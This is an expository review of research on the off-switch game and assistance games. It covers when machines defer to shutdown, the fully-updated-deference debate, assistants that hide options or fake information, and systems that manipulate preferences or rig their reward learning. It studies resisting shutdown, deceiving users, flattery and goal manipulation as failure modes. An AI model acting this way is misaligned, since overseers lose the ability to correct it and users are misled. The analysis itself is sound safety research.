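The test for missing features would not catch every error either. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as the same action, and the robot always performs the worse one. The person keeps ordering the better action, but the software counts every order as correctly predicted, so the robot passes the test. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down when ordered to.

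None of this contradicts the original theorem, which assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. A designer could also include sign errors among the robot's hypotheses. Carey accepts that this would work if the robot were uncertain about everything that could matter, but no practical system can reason about all possible worlds and rewards. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and works even when the rest of the program is faulty.

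A robot without programming errors might also fail to defer. Neth (2025) gives two reasons in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*: the robot might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

### Mistakes and forced choices

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U, but in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), it learns that belief from data. The paper uses a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the message is a set of choices the person has made between pairs of options. From these choices, the robot estimates the person's utility function and finds an alternative to the status quo. It then carries out the alternative, defers to the person or does nothing. A person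 who makes mistakes does so in much the same way as a Boltzmann-rational person.

| | Robot certain of the person's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational person** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Person who makes mistakes** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is sometimes optimal |

A robot that never represents its own uncertainty will therefore never have a reason to defer to a real person. This held in 1,000 simulations, each with a message of 30 noisy choices. A robot that reduced the choices to a single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three other robots kept a probability distribution instead, calculated with different degrees of accuracy, and made broadly similar decisions. The authors conclude that even a rough representation of uncertainty is better than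 none. If communicating reduces utility, a robot with no uncertainty will not defer even to a rational person.

Benavoli and colleagues then show that a rational person can appear to make mistakes. Suppose someone is comparing two jobs, one with better pay and one with better hours, and considers neither better overall. If a questionnaire forces them to choose, the weight they give to pay may vary a little each time, so they pick one job on Monday and the other on Tuesday. But they always choose a job that is better in both respects. The paper proves that a robot that assumes a single utility function will treat the changes of mind as random error. If the robot is also certain of the utility function it has learned, it will not defer to this person.

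Developers commonly collect preference data for language models this way, by asking people to pick the better of two answers. The paper proposes letting people say that they can't rank the options, and having the robot learn several utility functions at once. It proves that no alternative then dominates deferring to a rational person. This guarantee is weaker than the original one, because the theory does not determine what the robot should do when deferring is better in one respect and acting is better in another.

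### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can get further information only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that deference depends on how the robot can get information as well as on calibration.

In the earlier example, suppose the robot can disable its switch, observe the person until it knows U, and then act only if U is positive. This is worth 10p, the same as deferring to someone who never makes mistakes. Deferring to someone who errs with probability e is worth 10(p − e), so the robot gains more by keeping control when people make more mistakes. With p = 0.6 and e = 0.1, observing is worth 6 and deferring is worth 5, so the robot will disable its switch if observing reduces utility by less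 than 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, has made a general version of this objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and someone reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it doesn't know which of the other two theories is right. If it shuts down, people can make what they really want. But by its own standards, it would do better still to resist, find out which theory is right and act on it. An AI that expects to reach this point therefore has a reason to protect itself in advance.

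One reply is that an AI that has learned people's preferences correctly doesn't need to defer, because shutting it down would leave people worse off by their own standards. The danger is that it has learned the wrong preferences, which happens in the paperclip example because the AI gave no probability to the truth that people want neither paperclips nor staples. On this view, fully updated deference is another case of the misspecification that Carey described. But this doesn't restore the safeguard. Designers wanted an off switch in case the AI learned the wrong preferences, and uncertainty over the wrong set of hypotheses doesn't give the AI a lasting reason to respect the switch.

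Russell replied, in an exchange with Yudkowsky in the same post, that the example rests on a misunderstanding of his proposal. The AI is supposed to start with a broad prior and narrow it gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it still has something to learn. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out almost every other goal in advance.

Russell also argued that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action in the off-switch game. If it could do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking train tracks, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it and should ask first. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem with it. He thought a slightly wrong prior would be tolerable, because an AI that gave people 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had would probably still do far better for them than they could do unaided.

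Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when it expects to find no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. It then maximizes the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. Some uncertainty can remain however long the AI watches, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Yudkowsky expects that, under any learning rule people know how to write down, the final average will be far from what people value. The AI would then refuse to let anyone correct the rule.

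According to the post, the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Russell's argument about asking permission works best if people are good judges of the request. If they make mistakes, the AI should ask only when their decision is worth more than its own guess, as in the original game. His figure of 99.9 percent measures how well people do in the end, so it depends on the error in the prior having only a small effect. Designers can't assume a prior is safe just because it is nearly right, given the worst cases that Skalse and Abate found for discount factors and that Marklund and colleagues found for means and ends.

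### Deference that does not depend on the person's judgement

Other researchers try to make AI systems corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, without relying on what the person's decision reveals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch theorem covers only an AI that already tries to maximize a human's utility, and that building one is an open problem. The paper instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts updates to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that a small set of fixed utility functions guarantees corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where each player may see only part of the situation.

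Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking options first by whether they comply with the person's shutdown instruction, and only then by how well they perform the task, so that no number of completed tasks can outweigh compliance. A large fixed bonus for compliance would not guarantee this. If the bonus were 1,000 and each task were worth 10, an AI that could complete 101 tasks by staying on would gain by ignoring the instruction.

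An AI built this way obeys mistaken shutdown instructions as well as sensible ones, so it gives up the benefit of overruling people who are wrong. For example, a self-driving car would stop if a toddler told it to. The proposed answer is that the AI's surroundings have to make shutdown safe, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an aircraft's autopilot.

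## Models in which the person and the machine know different things

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Assistance games also usually assume that both players know the rules and follow matching policies. These assumptions are hard to defend for an assistant that reads thousands of pages on someone's behalf. Without them, an assistant with exactly the same goal as the person may still hide information or bypass the off switch, even if the person never makes a mistake.

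### Rules and conventions

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a CIRL game, the states, the available actions and the prior over θ are common knowledge. In the office-supplies example, the person has a reason to make one of each item only because they know what the robot can make and how it will interpret their choice.

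Two players who know all the rules can still misunderstand each other. Suppose an assistant is offered a delivery slot. Only the assistant knows whether the courier will come in the morning or the afternoon, and only the person knows which half of the day they will be out. All four combinations are equally likely. Accepting the slot is worth 2 if the person is home when the courier comes and −1 if they are out, and rejecting it is worth 0. The assistant can accept at once or ask "Shall I accept?", and the person can answer only yes or no.

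One good convention is that the assistant accepts morning slots at once and asks only about afternoon ones. The person can then infer from a question that the slot is in the afternoon, and says yes if they will be out in the morning. The reverse convention, in which the assistant asks only about morning slots, works equally well.

| Person is out | Courier comes | Question means "afternoon" to both | Question means "morning" to both | Assistant means "afternoon", person understands "morning" |
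|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Morning | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Afternoon | Morning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Morning | Afternoon | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Afternoon | Afternoon | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0** |

The payoffs come from an abstract example in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), where these two conventions are the only optimal pairs of policies. An assistant that accepted every slot without asking would earn 0.5 on average, which is more than it earns when its question is misunderstood.

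Each convention is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either one, so the players face an equilibrium selection problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore distinguish computing an optimal pair of policies from "solving" a CIRL game. Laidlaw and colleagues fix a human model first, which avoids the problem only if the model contains the right convention. The players could also learn a convention over repeated rounds, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study.

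### Assistants that hide information

Emmons and colleagues study partially observable assistance games, in which each player may see only part of the state and the assistant's actions can affect what the person sees. They say an action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but tell the person more. One observation tells the person more than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting details or adding noise, without knowing the true state.

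An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes when both play optimally. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the person's best choice is not to run it, which earns 0. The best assistant turns logging on first, which reveals any failed installation, so the person runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average.

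The paper finds three reasons to interfere, and the first applies even when the person is perfectly rational.

| Why the assistant interferes | How the person behaves | What removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on something only the assistant knows | Optimally | Free, unlimited messages to the person |
| To find out what the person wants | Picks whatever is best at that moment | Messages from the person, or a person who plays optimally |
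| To make a decision easier | Boltzmann-rational | A person who makes no mistakes |

In the example of the first reason, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software, and it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, someone choosing from the full list has a one in four chance of picking it. The best assistant removes the three incompatible versions. The person can take the shortened list at face value without knowing that the assistant has edited it.

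Whether the assistant has hidden anything depends on what the person knows. A person who knows only that versions are missing has less information than the full list would give. But if they also know the assistant's policy, they can infer that every version left on the list is compatible, which the full list would not reveal. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference, if we judge interference by the whole policy in this way.

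They also prove that the assistant doesn't need to edit the list if it can tell the person which versions work. But they expect the problem to persist in practice, because reading messages takes time, and because people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

In the example of the second reason, a person chooses between two computers for a job. The person cares a lot about whether a computer has a graphics processor or an ordinary one, and a little about the brand of an ordinary processor. Today both computers have ordinary processors, so the person's choice reveals only the brand they prefer, which is worth 1 point. Later the assistant must choose between the two types of processor for the person, and the right type is worth 10 points. An honest assistant has to guess the type, so if all preferences are equally likely, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant instead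 makes one of today's computers look as if it has a graphics processor, the person's choice reveals the type they prefer. The person loses half a point on average today, but the expected total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

This person plays suboptimally, though not by making random mistakes. An optimal player could choose the first computer to mean "graphics processor" and the second to mean "ordinary processor", regardless of brand. That would also earn 10.5 without any interference, but the two players would have to agree on the code beforehand. Emmons and colleagues consider such behaviour implausible. They accept that the assistant could reasonably ask the person about a single decision, but think asking would be cumbersome for many.

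The third reason depends on the Boltzmann model. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting, so a person who reads the summary expects that setting to be worth 4. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the worse setting 27 percent of the time if they know the better one is worth 1, but less than 2 percent of the time if they expect it to be worth 4. They earn 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

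This is weaker evidence than the first two examples. The summary's advantage is small, and it reverses for less reliable people. With β = 0.5, the manual yields 3.71 and the summary 3.52. The formula also leaves out how long or confusing the manual is. The summary helps only because people in the model become careless when they know that little is at stake. Both documents state which setting is better, so anyone who follows that advice does equally well with either.

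Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality the person could see and one that only the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products. When it had no private information, hiding any product reduced the average payoff. As its private information increased, it did best to hide more products, but only up to a point, because the person's knowledge of a hidden product went unused. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five products, making the choice itself.

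The paper uses "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the game and the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though they are less certain than they could have been. The same is true if they don't know the policy but have accurate probabilities about which one the assistant follows. The person who sees a graphics processor that isn't there neither knows the policy nor has accurate probabilities about it, and most people would say the assistant has deceived them.

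### Assistants that don't ask

Garber and colleagues apply the same idea to the off switch. Their partially observable off-switch game keeps the original's moves and shared payoff, but the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation. The person is rational, and there is no penalty for asking.

In the main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The code works on only one version of the person's operating system, either 1.0 ("legacy" code) or 2.0 ("modern" code). The assistant knows which kind of code it has, and the person knows which version they use. All four combinations of code and version are equally likely.

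| Person's version | Code | Payoff if the code runs | Result if the assistant always asks | Result if it asks only about modern code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Legacy | 3 | 0 (person refuses) | 3 |
| 1.0 | Modern | −5 (computer crashes) | 0 (person refuses) | 0 (person refuses) |
| 2.0 | Legacy | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.0 | Modern | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Average** | | | **1** | **1.75** |

A person with version 1.0 can't tell which code the assistant has, so to avoid a crash they refuse every request, including requests to run legacy code that would have worked. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking, and no other pair of policies earns as much as 1.75. The person behaves the same way in both columns, so the result doesn't depend on their inferring anything from the request.

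The original theorem still holds as a special case. If the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, always asking is optimal, even if neither knows the full state. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to ask.

It seems to follow that an assistant will ask more often if the person knows more, but Garber and colleagues prove that the opposite can happen. In their second example, the person has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the assistant has code of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

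| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type A** | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| **Type B** | −5 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the person can see only the first digit of the version number. They refuse requests on 1.0 and 1.1, because the code does harm on average across those two versions, and they accept on 2.0. Asking about type A prevents a loss of 2 on version 1.1 and blocks a gain of 1 on version 1.0, so asking is worthwhile. The assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1.

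If the person can see the whole number, they still refuse on 1.0 but accept on 1.1, where the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2. Asking about type A therefore no longer prevents the loss on 1.1, but it still blocks the gain on 1.0. The assistant now runs type A without asking, so the person has less control, although the average payoff rises to 4/3.

Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less often. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen, always asking is optimal. In the first example, this would earn an average of 2, because the person could allow exactly the code that works. But a limited channel can leave the person with less control than no channel. In one game, the assistant always asks when it can send no information, almost never asks when it has two possible messages, and can go back to always asking when it has three.

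When both players play optimally, extra information or communication never lowers their payoff. But if the person ignores what a request implies about the assistant's information, as many people might, more information can leave that person worse off.

Garber and colleagues prove that such games exist but leave open how often similar situations arise in practice. The rules of their games are also common knowledge. The researchers suggest future work on players with different priors, irrational people and longer games.

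### What the results count against

The original theorem is still correct, but it supports a narrower safety claim than it might seem to. People most need an off switch for machines that know things they don't, and with such machines, a rational person and an uncertain machine are not enough to ensure that the machine asks. A Berkeley dissertation, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, presents the off-switch results as revisiting "past guarantees". *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes them as directly relevant to overseeing AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that machines that would each defer alone may not defer together, so the original result may also fail with several machines.

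The results are less damaging to the framework itself, which researchers used to find these incentives and to prove when better communication removes them. The optimal solutions also give the person the highest payoff that the players' information allows, so by the game's own measure a machine that doesn't ask is helping. But proponents hoped that a shared goal would be enough to keep people in control, and these examples show that sharing a goal can give the machine a reason to bypass them.

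Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that avoids shutdown only when this maximizes the person's payoff is still a concern, because the payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. If it leaves something out, a policy that is optimal in the game may be bad for the person, who may have no chance to stop it. They want designers to weigh payoff against deference for each use.

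Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all interference is bad, since every case in their model benefits the person. They expect real assistants to interfere for a mixture of good and bad reasons, and suggest that future systems could tell users when they are interfering and let users override the interference. This matters because a user who sees only a shortened list can't tell why the assistant shortened it.

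*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the assistant a set of fixed utility functions, one of which rewards deference so heavily that no gain on the task can outweigh it. The assistant then always asks, whatever it and the person each know, but it no longer maximizes a single reward shared with the person. In the file-deletion game, always asking reduces the average payoff from 1.75 to 1 if the assistant can't tell the person which code it has.

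## Formal results on preferences that change or can be influenced

In all the games so far, the assistant cannot change the person's reward parameter θ. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Two of its co-authors, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, also helped write the 2016 definition of an assistance game. The paper shows that when a machine can change what people want, an instruction to satisfy their preferences is incomplete. It compares eight ways of completing the instruction and finds that each can lead to unwanted influence or to a machine that does almost nothing.

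### A model in which rewards can change

Carroll and colleagues call their model a dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP). It is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, with a set of states S, a set of reward parameters Θ, a set of machine actions A and one reward function R_θ for each θ. The important change is in the transition function:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This function gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together, so the machine's action can change both, whereas in a CIRL game it can change only the state. Here θ covers anything in the person's mind that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs and moods. The authors would prefer not to say that someone's reward has changed just because they no longer want breakfast after eating it, but current learning methods often can't separate such effects from real changes in preference.

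The model is simpler than an assistance game in one respect, because the machine already knows the person's present reward and how it will change. The authors think this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulties can't be due to missing information.

In one example, a feed shows a user one item a day for ten days, either news or gossip. At first, a news item is worth 5 to the user and a gossip item 2. Seeing a single gossip item permanently changes the user's tastes, and from the next day news is worth 1 and gossip 9.

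| The feed shows | Total by the original tastes | Total by the changed tastes | Total by the tastes held each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| News every day | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Gossip every day | 20 | 90 | 83 |

The last total is 83 because the user still has the original tastes when the first gossip item arrives, so that item counts for 2 and the other nine count for 9 each.

The original tastes favour news and the changed tastes favour gossip. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, as in this example. The model doesn't determine which reward function should count.

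More detailed numbers wouldn't necessarily be enough to decide whether a system should influence someone's preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He initially rates this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100. In another example with identical numbers, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, but a rule that depends only on the numbers must treat them the same way. A fuller description could distinguish the two cases, but designers would have to know which facts matter morally and get them from the person.

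### What common training methods reward

Most training methods maximize a sum of rewards and assume the reward function is fixed. If the person's preferences change along the way, the behavior the machine learns depends on when the feedback comes.

Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time. A click reflects the user's tastes at that moment, so these systems in effect maximize total value, judging each day by the tastes the user has that day. In the feed example, that means showing gossip, because it gives a total of 83 rather than 50.

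Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the rewards they will have, compared with a policy of inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition includes accidental side effects, but it requires a baseline, which is hard to choose for a social media feed. Researchers have used chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all as baselines. In the example, inaction means showing news.

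The user's greater enjoyment of the later items justifies the gossip feed only if a 9 from the changed user and a 5 from the original user measure the same thing. Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong when a machine assumes they do. Suppose a person in one state of mind values being left alone at 5 and an intervention at 0, and in another state values them at 25 and 20. In both states, the person prefers to be left alone. But each intervention puts the person in the second state for the next round, and leaving them alone returns them to the first. A machine that maximizes the running total will therefore keep intervening, because that yields 20 a round instead of 5.

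Another method is to learn a model of the person's reward once and then train a machine to maximize it. On one interpretation, this counts only the person's initial reward. The feed would then show news, since 50 is more than 20. It may seem that such a machine has no reason to influence anyone, but the paper gives two counterexamples:

- If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward, the system will keep him one. If he changes his mind by chance, it will try to change it back. Learning his reward again later may not help, because by then he may simply repeat the preference that the system has maintained.
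- Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A machine that maximizes his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although his new reward is −10 at every step.

When language models are trained with human feedback, people usually judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues liken this to counting only the person's final reward, which gives the model an incentive to win the reader over by any means available, including flattery and hiding information. They acknowledge that these comparisons depend on idealized assumptions, such as that the machine's data reveal the person's state of mind. Whether real recommender systems have learned long-term strategies for influencing people is a separate, empirical question.

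### How far ahead the machine plans

A machine that plans only a short way ahead can still have a reason to influence people. In the feed example, a machine that plans for one day shows news, since 5 is more than 2. But over two days gossip is better, with a total of 2 + 9 = 11 against 10 for news.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people with two possible reward functions, when the change is predictable and permanent. If the machine can earn a higher long-run average reward by changing the person than by leaving them as they are, influencing them is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon. The theorem applies when the total reward is calculated using the preferences the person holds at each moment.

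Short horizons create other incentives. Clickbait brings an immediate click but makes users trust the recommendations less, and only a machine that plans further ahead takes that loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The relationship between horizon length and the incentive to influence users can also reverse more than once. In one of their constructed examples, influence yields a reward of −10 in each of the first two rounds and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction yields 1 a round. Influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds, but not for shorter or longer ones.

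It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video separately, but judged each choice by the user's watch time for the whole session. If engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that a long-term planner would choose.

### Eight notions of alignment

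The paper then compares eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. It proposes two of them, the constrained rule and the last one, ParetoUD.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | What the feed shows | A case where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Gossip | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Gossip | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if it plans only one step ahead |
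| Initial reward | The person at the start | News | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the machine | News | Pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the machine may not alter how they change | News | Rules out welcome influence, such as good therapy |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | News | Serves clickbait |
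| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Designers may choose the wrong version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | News | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as inaction by every reward the person could come to have:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_inaction) for every θ in Θ

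EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ. Among the policies that pass this test, ParetoUD selects one for which no other passing policy has a higher EU_θ for one θ without having a lower EU_θ for another. Gossip fails the test because the original user gives it 20 and news 50.

The rule allows some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The machine may therefore encourage either career. But in many settings, whatever the machine does, some possible version of the person will object. The more versions designers include, the less the machine can do, and leaving some out means deciding that their objections don't count.

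Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either build a very cautious machine or make difficult moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a person's past and future selves. They use deliberately simple examples to prove that each rule can fail, but they don't estimate how often it would.

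### Influencing what the machine learns

A machine that is still learning what someone wants may have a further reason to influence them, because doing so can steer what it learns towards a goal that is easy to achieve. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given a complete history of actions and observations.

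The process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment that the machine's actions can't change. Learning then consists of finding out which environment μ the machine is in from the history h:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

A weaker condition is that the learning process is unriggable, which means that the machine's choice of policy doesn't change the reward function it learns on average.

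In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer from either parent as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 after learning that banking is right and 1 after learning that medicine is.

| What the child knows about the parents | Does it matter whom the child asks? | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | Uninfluenceable |
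| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Yes if they disagree, but not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Riggable |

In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking the mother also costs 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her and earns 9, because asking the father would earn only 1. Yet asking the father scores higher under either reward function, since it avoids the cost. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the machine to sacrifice reward in this way.

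A riggable process can also give the machine an incentive not to learn. In a small simulated world, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The machine had this information but asked neither parent, because its rule kept the odds between doctor and banker at 50–50 until it received an answer. It went straight for the banker's money, with an expected reward of 4.9, but its reward was −0.1 under the correct reward function, the doctor's.

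A machine can still have reason to manipulate its goal when the process that sets the goal is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that the goal is for its own side to lose. The probability that its goal ends up being a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the machine reverses its goal.

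Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers could tell the machine to maximize the reward that someone would have written down an hour later if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written. This method resembles the natural-shifts rule and has a similar drawback, because it leaves out anything the person learns from the machine, including good reasons to change their mind. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers may have to choose between protecting the process from the machine and being able to correct it themselves.

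*Learning and manipulating learning* objects that when a machine clearly can influence the reward, a prior that rules this out may involve strange assumptions about the world. Uninfluenceable learning stops the machine from gaining by changing the reward it is learning, but the person may still change.

### What it means for a reward to be fixed

An assistance game satisfies the definition of uninfluenceable learning, because θ is set before the first move and no action changes it. Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning human biases, argued similarly in a debate with Armstrong that a machine playing an assistance game optimally will not rig its learning, as judged by the game's own prior.

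Armstrong agreed that a machine can't rig what it learns about something outside its influence, but he thought many learning rules only appear to learn about such things. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to people wanting cake and people wanting death, and updates on whatever the programmer says. If death is easier to provide, the machine has an incentive to trick the programmer into saying "death". An assistance game avoids this if its human model treats a tricked answer as poor evidence of θ, so avoiding the problem depends on the human model as well as on a fixed θ.

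Armstrong also argued that calling a reward "fixed" means little, because a fixed reward can depend on past events. He gave the example of a robot that manipulates someone with propaganda or drugs. A single reward favoured the person's original goals before the manipulation and their new goals after it.

A single reward function could also describe the feed example. It would value news at 5 and gossip at 2 for users who have never seen gossip, and news at 1 and gossip at 9 for those who have. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in general, once designers have decided how to score complete histories, there is always an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward that has the same optimal policies as the DR-MDP.

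A static θ can therefore describe changing tastes, but it doesn't determine whether the changed tastes should count. In an assistance game, that depends on which values of θ the designers include and how they model the relation between θ and the person's behaviour. If they assume that the user always knows θ and acts nearly rationally, the history-dependent reward will fit the user's choices better than the original tastes do. The machine will then show gossip every day, and nothing in its calculations will indicate a mistake.

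Shah agreed that considering every possible reward function while assuming that people are rational would produce very strange and probably unsafe results. He also granted that assistance games come nowhere near solving the problem of people learning new preferences. Armstrong's example was someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Most people would let a machine gently persuade this person to try one, but would not let it force heroin on anyone or prevent people from ever acquiring a new taste. To tell these cases apart, a machine needs assumptions about which changes are legitimate, and the rules of an assistance game don't include any.

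### Preferences that vary from round to round

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues relax the assumption of a static θ differently. In their repeated game, each round has its own preference, which only the human sees. In the main results, these preferences come from a sequence set in advance. In each round, the human acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward they earned.

The paper measures success by regret, the difference between what the players earn and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The paper gives efficient algorithms that achieve this when regret is measured against a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best fixed pair's total. Their regret grows roughly as T^(3/4).

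No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard. The proof uses the known problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. Suppose a person can send k different signals and an assistant can cook many dishes, each of which suits some moods. Choosing a dish for each signal means choosing k sets of moods, and guaranteeing more than 63 percent of the best coverage is computationally hard. The problem remains hard even if the person's signals serve only to communicate.

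These guarantees also require a lot of the human. In every round, the human has to:

- remember their preferences from all earlier rounds
- use them to calculate a good pair of policies for both players
- follow the human half of that pair, even if the assistant hasn't yet learned its half
- change policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

The assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it sees. If the two players also agree in advance on a code for announcing new policies, regret grows only about as fast as √T, but the human must then send a coded sequence of actions at every change of policy. The paper therefore allows preferences to vary, but it assumes the human carries out a demanding algorithm, and it doesn't show that ordinary people would get the same results.

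The outcome is worse if an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier play. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human can send only two signals, and the players earn 1 each time the assistant guesses the preference correctly. Over T rounds, the least common preference occurs at most T/3 times. In hindsight, the players could have used one signal for each of the other two preferences and earned at least 2T/3.

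The adversary knows how likely each player is to make each choice, but not what they will actually choose. The assistant can guess a preference correctly more than half the time only if it responds to some signal with that preference more than half the time. Each signal can meet this condition for at most one preference, so with two signals the assistant guesses at least one preference correctly no more than half the time. The adversary picks that preference in every round, so the players earn at most T/2 on average. Their regret is therefore at least 2T/3 − T/2 = T/6. Over 600 rounds, they earn at most 300 on average, whereas a fixed code would have earned at least 400, and playing longer doesn't reduce the average loss per round.

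This example doesn't rule out the 63 percent target, since 63 percent of 400 is about 253, but the same argument with five preferences and four signals does. A fixed code would then earn at least 480 in 600 rounds, and 63 percent of that is about 303, slightly more than the 300 the players can expect.

An adversary is a poor model of ordinary influence because it can choose any preference at any time, and does so to make the players fail. An assistant influences someone through its own actions, often gradually, and usually gains most by making the person easier to satisfy. The lower bound therefore doesn't show that assistance must fail whenever an assistant can affect what people want.

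The positive results don't cover influence either, because they require a preset sequence of preferences. Regret can also be small when influence is large. In the feed example, the user has the original tastes on the first day and the changed tastes on the other nine. The best choices for that sequence of tastes would earn 5 + 9 × 9 = 86 points. Showing gossip every day earns 83, so the regret is only 3, even though by the user's original tastes ten days of gossip are worth 20 points and ten days of news are worth 50.

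## Arguments from the fact that people are part of the physical world

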